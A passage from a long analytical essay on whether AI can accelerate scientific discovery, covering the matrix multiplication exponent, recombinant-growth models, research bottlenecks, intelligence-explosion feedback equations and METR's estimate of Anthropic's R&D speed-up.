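| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1981 | 2.522 | Schönhage |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | Vassilevska Williams |
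| 2024 | 2.3713 | Alman and five colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | Google DeepMind |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

The matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990, and by only 0.005 over the next 34 years. A levelling-off curve fitted to these figures in 2024 would have put the minimum near 2.37. Many specialists expected it to be 2, though they had little evidence. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that he wanted the answer to be 2 "because it's beautiful". Strassen said no five times when asked whether 2 was possible.

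The specialists did know why progress had slowed. For decades, every improvement had come from refining a single approach, the laser method. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, three researchers proved in 2015 that the standard version of this method could not bring the exponent below 2.3725, and that broad generalisations of it could not get below about 2.3078. These limits applied only to the laser method, so a different approach might go lower.

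OpenAI's AI found one that did. Its method, which draws on the mathematics of multiplying polynomials, brought the exponent down to 2.25 in October 2026. At the pace of the previous three decades, this step would have taken most of a thousand years. Computer scientists soon reworked the result, including Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* how three other computer scientists proved that this kind of argument could go no lower than 2.25. At that point, the new limit looked just like the earlier ones, each of which applied to only one approach.

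On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so this time the limit was real and no method can do better. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of computing network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. This would eventually make the network smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, which is a contradiction.

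Hardly anyone had expected this. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof of any floor above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Gasarch had guessed in October that 2.25 might be the final answer, partly because it is a tidy number, but he admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

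A result's tidiness is an unreliable sign that it is final. Until October, the best method for multiplying two n-digit whole numbers had taken about n·log n steps, which had also looked tidy enough to be final. Then OpenAI's AI found a slightly faster method.

The floor was thus lower than decades of records had suggested, but higher than the specialists' taste had suggested. Progress did slow after 1990, but this was because of the approach people were using, so the slowdown was little guide to how much improvement was left. A forecaster in 2024 could have learned this from the 2015 proof, but the proof couldn't show when somebody would find another approach.

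The floor applies to methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide numbers. For circuits that work on single bits, the question is still open, as Computational Complexity points out. The result also won't make computers faster, because methods with very low exponents are faster only for impractically large matrices. The result greatly improved people's understanding, but it also showed that the exponent can't be improved any further.

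### Weitzman's recombinant growth

Even if each technology has a limit, people can combine technologies in new ways. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared invention to an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. A successful cross becomes a parent for further crosses.

Suppose people start with 100 ideas and try every pair, and one pair in a hundred produces a new idea. There are 4,950 pairs, so the first round adds about 50 ideas. If people then try all the new pairs each round, the total grows from 100 to 150, 212, 324, 624, 2,044 and 20,980. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then explodes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article about such models, notes that average income over the past two thousand years has a similar shape. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a related model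 to explain why the Industrial Revolution came so suddenly after a long period of slow change.

The explosion can't last, because somebody has to test the pairs. The final round in the example takes about 1.9 million tests. If 10,000 researchers each tested 20 pairs a year, that round would take more than nine years, and the next would take more than a thousand. From then on, they would find about 2,000 new ideas a year, no matter how many pairs were left to test. Weitzman's main conclusion is that the eventual limit on growth is how fast people can turn promising ideas into usable ones.

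Patent records fit the first part of this account. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites a study which found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (Klein, 2015) quotes a 2015 patent study which found that inventors now introduce fundamentally new components much more slowly, though the possible combinations remain practically infinite. So inventors could be running short of new components without running out of combinations to try.

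### The best of many recipes

Most combinations are useless. When another economist presented calculations of this kind at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones, who also worked on the study of declining research productivity, built this problem into his model, in which each recipe has a random quality and people use only the best one they have found.

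Suppose that good recipes are rare in the way that an exponential distribution describes, so that the share of recipes better than x is e^(−θx). This is a thin tail, which means that outstanding recipes are extremely rare. Among K recipes, about K·e^(−θx) are better than x. The best recipe, Z, lies roughly where that number falls to one:

Z = ln K / θ

Doubling the number of recipes therefore improves the best one by a fixed amount, and exponential growth in K gives only linear progress. But K can grow much faster than that. With N ingredients, each of which can be in a recipe or not, there are K = 2^N recipes, so

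Z = N·ln 2 / θ

Twice as many ingredients make the best recipe twice as good. If N grows exponentially, so does Z, even though the tail is thin.

The result depends heavily on how rare good recipes are. The table gives the approximate quality of the best recipe in three cases. In the second, quality follows the Gompertz distribution, which has an even thinner tail, and in the third, all qualities between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

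| Ingredients | Recipes | Exponential tail | Gompertz tail | Ceiling at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.9990 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 2.7 | 1.0000 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 27.7 | 3.4 | 1.0000 |
| 80 | about 10^24 | 55.5 | 4.0 | 1.0000 |

If the number of ingredients doubles at regular intervals, the best recipe improves exponentially in the first case, linearly in the second and hardly at all in the third. With a distribution that has a somewhat thicker tail, such as the lognormal, the best recipe would improve faster than exponentially.

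Jones gets exponential growth by assuming that the quality of ideas has no ceiling, so his model can't show that this assumption is true. It isn't true in general, because there are infinitely many possible methods for multiplying matrices and none has an exponent below 9/4. Jones's evidence is that the numbers of patents and papers have risen steeply, as his model predicts for valuable ideas, but these counts may mostly reflect the number of researchers.

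He also assumes that when researchers master a new ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. Going from 80 ingredients to 81 adds about 10^24 recipes. If researchers have to test recipes one at a time, K can only grow as fast as the number of tests, and the best recipe improves with the logarithm of their effort. Weitzman's limit on testing therefore produces the same pattern as Rescher's law.

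Faster testing alone hardly helps. A machine that checked a billion recipes a second could test every combination of about 55 ingredients in a year, and one a thousand times faster could test every combination of about 65. Over the next few decades, progress from new combinations therefore depends on how well researchers can rule out bad recipes without trying them.

### Prediction and understanding in biology

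Biology has a short list of parts that can interact in an enormous number of ways. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, and about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. If each gene could only be on or off, there would be 2^20,000 possible states, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

That number exaggerates the difficulty, because genes act in groups and cells use only a tiny fraction of the possible states. But testing even pairs of genes is a lot of work. There are about 200 million pairs of human genes, so a laboratory that tested a million pairs a year would need two centuries, and the results might hold for only one type of cell.

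The 2019 essay *Is biology too complex to ever understand?* suggests that parts of biology may never have the short, general laws that physics has. Its main example is the lac operon, a set of three genes that helps bacteria digest lactose. Biologists have studied it for six decades, but the textbook account is still incomplete. The essay also notes that biomedical researchers publish more than 100 articles an hour, more than anyone could read, and proposes recording results in databases that computers could draw conclusions from.

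Prediction can replace some of the missing understanding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences without providing a theory of how they fold. Doctors can now cure nearly all cases of hepatitis C, partly with drugs that block a viral protein whose workings scientists don't fully understand. In the opinion column *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) goes further and expects future treatments to come from pattern recognition in huge datasets instead of "a human-like understanding of science".

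Deutsch answers this in *The Fabric of Reality* by imagining an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could ask it whether their spaceship would fly, but they would still have to design the spaceship. His argument is weaker if a computer can also propose designs and test billions of them with the oracle. Even so, something has to narrow the search, because no computer could try all the combinations of 20,000 genes.

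Developing the hepatitis C drugs also required some understanding of the virus. Researchers first had to identify its proteins and learn to grow its genetic material in cells. This knowledge narrowed their search, and much of the remaining work was trial and error.

Over the next few decades, what scientists can predict will depend largely on the data they have. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Biologists have no comparable collection for most of what happens inside a living cell, and they can build one only as fast as they can run the experiments.

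## Under what conditions would AI make discovery accelerate?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to make biology advance about ten times as fast, even though experiments take time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists, which he described as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought might arrive as early as 2026.

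In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research institute, made the broader claim that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By a century of progress they mean what the world would achieve by 2125 at roughly the pace of the past hundred years. The decade starts once AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expected within twenty years. The claim is about average progress across all technology, so it could come true with little progress in medicine.

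Both predictions are for roughly a tenfold speed-up over a limited time. Some people expect much more, because AI can also do research on AI.

### A jump, a faster exponential or an acceleration

If AI multiplies research effort by a fixed amount, discovery gets a one-time speed-up. Suppose a technology doubles every ten years, the number of researchers does too, and twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If AI then makes every researcher ten times as productive, the technology at first improves ten times as fast. But each further percentage gain takes more effort, so growth gradually falls back to one doubling every ten years. From then on, the technology stays about 33 years ahead of where it would have been without AI.

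Growth becomes a faster exponential if research effort keeps growing at a higher rate. If effort starts doubling every year because companies buy more chips to run AI researchers, the technology in this example will eventually double every year too. It will keep that pace only as long as companies add chips fast enough to keep effort doubling every year.

Growth keeps accelerating only if the technology itself supplies enough extra research effort. AI software could do this, because more efficient software can run more AI researchers on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a policy paper, describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that this loop could lead to runaway progress (Stan,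 *The window for action may close*, 2026).

### The research feedback equation

Most economic models of this loop start from an equation that Charles Jones, of the research productivity study, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

- **A** is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving.
- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers or their equivalent in AI systems.
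- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well researchers work side by side. At 1, twice as many make twice as much progress. At 0.5, they make only 41% more because they duplicate each other's work.
- **φ** (phi) describes how existing technology affects further progress. It is above zero if better tools make the next improvement easier, and below zero if the easy improvements are gone.

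Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R = cA, where c depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·c^λ·A^(φ+λ−1)

The growth rate rises with A only if the exponent is positive, which means that λ is greater than 1 − φ. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as

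λ/(1 − φ) > 1

This fraction is the returns to research, the number of times a technology's level doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. If a technology has been growing at a steady percentage rate, A^(φ−1)·R^λ must have stayed constant, so (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. Economists can therefore estimate the returns by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort.

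The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year and λ is 1.

| Doubling | Returns of 0.5 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

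With returns of 0.5, AI researchers keep improving their own software, but only linearly. Growth is exponential with returns of 1 and hyperbolic with returns of 2. In the hyperbolic case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. The acceleration also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and returns stay at 2, each doubling takes only 16% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 75 months.

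### How large are the returns?

The returns differ widely between technologies. The figures Bloom and his colleagues collected imply returns of about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip, 0.2 for corn yields and 0.3 for the American economy as a whole.

High returns matter for this argument only if the technology can do research on itself. Corn can't do that, but chips could if AI researchers ran on them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats chip technology as a separate feedback loop from software. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme version in 1985. If chips double in speed in two years, and the AI researchers who design the next chips run on them, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite four years after the start. But chip makers also have to build and equip factories,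 and faster thinking shortens that work much less.

Most estimates of the returns to research effort in AI software are close to 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because AI companies have been adding staff and chips at about that rate. The returns are then ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

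That result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and his colleagues list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. If research effort tripled each year, these would imply returns of 0.4 to 2.1. The growth in effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same gain in efficiency implies lower returns.

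*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used a different model and estimated the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 2025 work for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. The estimates draw on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Every range includes values at which the feedback loop would fade and values at which it would run away.

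### Does a century in a decade need a runaway loop?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction depends surprisingly little on the returns to research. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the total effort of AI systems was growing 25-fold a year. AI effort grew this fast because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year and the chips available to run models increased about 2.5-fold.

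They calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. The feedback equation gives a similar answer, about 850-fold if λ is 1 and effort would otherwise have grown by 4% a year. The value of φ makes no difference, because discoveries get harder by the same amount whether people make them in a century or a decade. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold.

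Even that is far below the growth they expect. In their conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers just as companies run out of power for larger training runs, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Efficiency and the number of chips still grow, though more slowly than before, and research effort rises ten-million-fold over the following decade. The equation implies this would produce about 320 years of progress if λ is 1 and about 220 if λ is 0.5.

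AI could therefore produce a century of progress in a decade without returns above 1, but only if extra thinking can substitute for everything else research needs, including equipment, materials and time.

### When some steps take a fixed time

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and for two of them everyone is waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond. If AI does the rest infinitely fast, the project still takes two years, so the gain is at most fivefold. In general, if a share u of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes

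1 / (u + (1 − u)/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors. With u at 20%, speeding up the rest tenfold makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and speeding it up a hundredfold makes it 4.8 times as fast. If all research were like this, the most anyone could get is half a century in a decade. Amodei's tenfold speed-up needs a fixed share below 10%.

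In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty writes that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Automation is also harder than it looks. The biologist Sam Rodriques spent six months tracing the failure of a project in his laboratory to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket.

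Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, knows about these delays. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Little of that delay came from waiting for cells to grow. Amodei thinks people clever enough to see the connections could make hundreds of such discoveries.

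Fixed steps also limit how quickly one project finishes, but not how many can run at once. A laboratory that runs fifty projects at once and finishes each five times as fast completes 250 times as many as one that runs a single project at the original speed. The gain is smaller when each discovery depends on the last. Ten such discoveries that each need a year of experiments take ten years, however many AI systems work on them. Amodei cites this as a reason he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

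Clinical trials are his hardest case. He says they are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. He notes that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. But those vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because governments paid for much of the work in advance and infections were so common that the trials produced results within months. A drug against ageing would take far longer to test, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably showed whether it worked.

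### Ways around a bottleneck

Researchers can sometimes shorten a slow step. McCarty suggests replacing the laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh species that divides in less than ten. Making DNA has become about 200 times cheaper since 2000, which lets laboratories test more designs, but the price stopped falling around 2020.

A computer simulation of a whole cell would save much more time. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build one, but they need better measurements of real cells first. Biologists can't yet predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium, and they don't know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s genes do. Simulation would therefore do less to relieve bottlenecks in the first years after powerful AI arrives than it would later.

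MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse old data, and robots could run more experiments in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the research effort needed by another factor of ten to allow for physical limits. This is the least convincing step in their calculation, because if the limit is a trial that takes a year, no amount of extra thinking will shorten it.

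Their other reply is that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. That is true of an average across fields, but the average depends on how much weight each field gets. A decade that produced a century's worth of new mathematics and very few new medicines might satisfy their prediction, but it would refute Amodei's.

### Tasks that resist automation

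In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied another kind of bottleneck, in which AI can do only some of the tasks in a process. As machines make those tasks cheaper, the tasks that still need people account for more of the cost and limit total output. Something similar happened in farming. Machines made farms far more productive, but farming became a small part of the economy, and the economy as a whole didn't grow as fast as farm productivity.

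Tadepalli applies their model to research. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, with unlimited computing power, and people do the rest. Total research output can then rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people would achieve without AI. Here σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research.

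| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest gain if σ is 0 | Highest gain if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 134,000-fold |

The limit is the same as for a project with fixed delays when σ is 0, but much looser when σ is 0.61, because AI can then partly make up for a shortage of human work. Better experimental design and simulation could raise σ in biology, so the disagreement over ways around bottlenecks is partly about how large σ is.

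Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automation can continue indefinitely without making growth explode. If AI automates a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the limit grows exponentially, by 11% a year when σ is 0 and by 31% when σ is 0.61. Once AI can do every task, the limit disappears, so the last few per cent of tasks matter more than all the earlier ones.

### Is AI's own loop strong enough?

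The feedback equation assumed that twice as much efficiency is worth twice as many researchers. Cunningham and his colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, without more staff or chips, if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient.

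They put the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, measuring ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that AI isn't yet driving its own acceleration, though they think the gain per point has been rising. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

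The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated on 27 September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop is five to ten times too weak to keep itself going. His chart of the loop's strength cites the Cunningham model, but the figures in that paper imply that less than a doubling of its strength would be enough.

Most of the difference could come from how much AI helps researchers. In the Cunningham model, a gap of five to ten times would mean AI had made them about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey the paper cites estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

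A second calculation with the model gives a gap similar to Naam's. By one estimate in the paper, each point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of a company's research budget, each point adds 1.5 to 3% to total research effort, a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Companies don't publish how much of their research budget goes to running AI researchers, but even at the higher estimate, it would have to be about half to close the gap.

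Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign of a runaway in the data, though he wrote before the November 2026 measurements. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

His conclusion is compatible with very fast progress, because the threshold is for growth without additional chips or people, and AI companies keep adding both. Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, wrote in his introduction to it that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

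### What happens after full automation

The forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises Davidson's 2023 model-based estimate of the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

His 2025 work with Houlden models what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. In their model, the returns fall as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration ends on its own.

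Cunningham's and Naam's figures are for a loop in which people still do much of the work, so a weak loop today doesn't refute Davidson's model. But the model is of little use for predicting the next year if full automation is further away than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but that a fully autonomous system doesn't exist yet and is "not inevitable".

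Tadepalli's model connects the two stages. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each chip. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still do hold back the rest, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, but with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that drew every parameter from its plausible range, an explosion occurred 49% of the time.

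Those results depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains had an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is probably too high as an overall forecast, because Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models. Either need could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

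### The length of one round

Each round of the feedback loop takes time, because somebody has to design, train and test each new AI before it can contribute to the next. Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In the table above, the fifth doubling takes three months when the returns are 2, but the tenth would take 16 days. If training took three months, AI companies couldn't keep to that schedule by training a new model for each doubling.

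In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, so larger improvements per round don't help. He thinks it very unlikely that every part of AI development can become arbitrarily fast. Some parts, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds, but they would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same.

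Ord finds another path plausible, in which growth accelerates while AI takes over from people and shortens each round of improvement, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. If the shortest possible round took three months and each round doubled AI's ability, that ability would grow 16-fold a year. Even a brief period of acceleration could therefore lead to much faster progress than people have ever managed.

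### From research to the whole economy

If AI makes the economy richer, companies can pay for more chips, laboratories and robots, which may remove some of the bottlenecks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for this larger loop in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), asking whether AI could make the world economy grow by around 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now.

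The main argument for acceleration is that AI would let companies manufacture labour. A company today can double its machines but can't double the world's workforce. If AI and robots could replace workers, doubling all the machines would double output. Each doubling would also pay for more research, so output would more than double the next time. Population growth and invention once reinforced each other in the same way, and growth in the number of machines would now take the place of population growth.

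Erdil and Besiroglu also took seriously the objections that governments might restrict AI, physical production might hit bottlenecks, and companies might automate slowly. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can do most human work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Wrong numbers or the wrong model?

Much of the disagreement between Naam, Davidson and Tadepalli is about parameters, and better data could narrow it. AI companies know how fast their software is becoming more efficient and how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and his colleagues ask them to publish these figures. Laboratories could also, in principle, measure the share of fixed time in biology by recording how long they spend waiting.

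Other disagreements are about whether the equation describes research at all. It treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they couldn't, the 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe overstates how much the extra AI researchers could discover, at least until each is as good as the best human researchers.

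The equation also assumes that φ and λ stay the same as technology improves. Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited stretch, because returns may change later. They must fall if a technology nears a limit, as gas power stations have done. One part of a technology can also limit improvement in the whole. If two parts of a training program each use half the computing, making one of them perfectly efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole program. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" that end when the part AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck.

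Better AI software also may not lead to better science. AI improves fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer, including much of AI research. Cunningham and his colleagues show that AI progress could accelerate on these tasks without accelerating on the messier work that matters to the rest of the economy. A biologist who thinks missing measurements are the main limit could accept a return of 2 for AI software and still expect no acceleration in biology.

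To settle that dispute, researchers would have to learn how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this for AI research, where experiments run on computers and companies know what they cost, but their results were inconclusive.

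## How much has AI sped up research so far?

By late 2026, one leading AI company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. AI had also helped solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Laboratory scientists say that AI saves them several hours a week, but nobody has shown that they make discoveries faster as a result.

### What METR found at Anthropic

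From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

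The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Its main public support is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to the notice that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration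 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The agreement adds little evidence, since both estimates come from Anthropic's data. It is also unclear which way the company's interests would bias the number. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its own safety policy treats a doubling as dramatic acceleration.

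### A faster pace or a single jump

A year of data can make a one-time jump look like a faster pace. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large new model adds an extra 10 points. Progress that year looks 1.7 times as fast as normal, but scores rise by 15 again the next year.

Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, in April 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the data on public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the pace of progress. He thinks METR's data on unreleased models rule this out, because scores kept climbing quickly afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits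 well.

A harder objection is that AI agents may not have caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out, in an addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's models had begun improving twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been responsible. The likely cause was reasoning training. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but sped up by about as much in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

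This would explain the timing even if AI did none of the research, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It doesn't fit METR's view of the present, but the reasons for that view are in the redacted evidence. More data could distinguish the two explanations, because a new training method raises the pace once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it. By late 2026 Anthropic had about a year of faster progress, which is too short to show whether the pace was still rising.

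### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training, which adds progress at some rate c, and because researchers find better methods, which adds progress at a rate s. The total is c + s. If c stays the same and the total doubles, the contribution from better methods has to rise from s to c + 2s, which is

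2 + c/s

times its old rate. With c between half of s and equal to s, researchers must find better methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, she raises the estimate to about tenfold, which means every researcher would do ten days of work each day.

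Cotra's estimate of a 4- to 9-fold gain depends heavily on its assumption about how much labour and experiments each contribute to the result. If labour accounted for two thirds, the range would be 3- to 5-fold, and if it accounted for one third, the range would be 8- to 27-fold. The gain of about 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report is therefore weaker confirmation of the estimate than it looks.

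The staff reports are weak evidence too. In the spring, Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure. Taken literally, it means that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic survey more people, reframe its questions and offer more detailed answer choices.

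### Eight times the code

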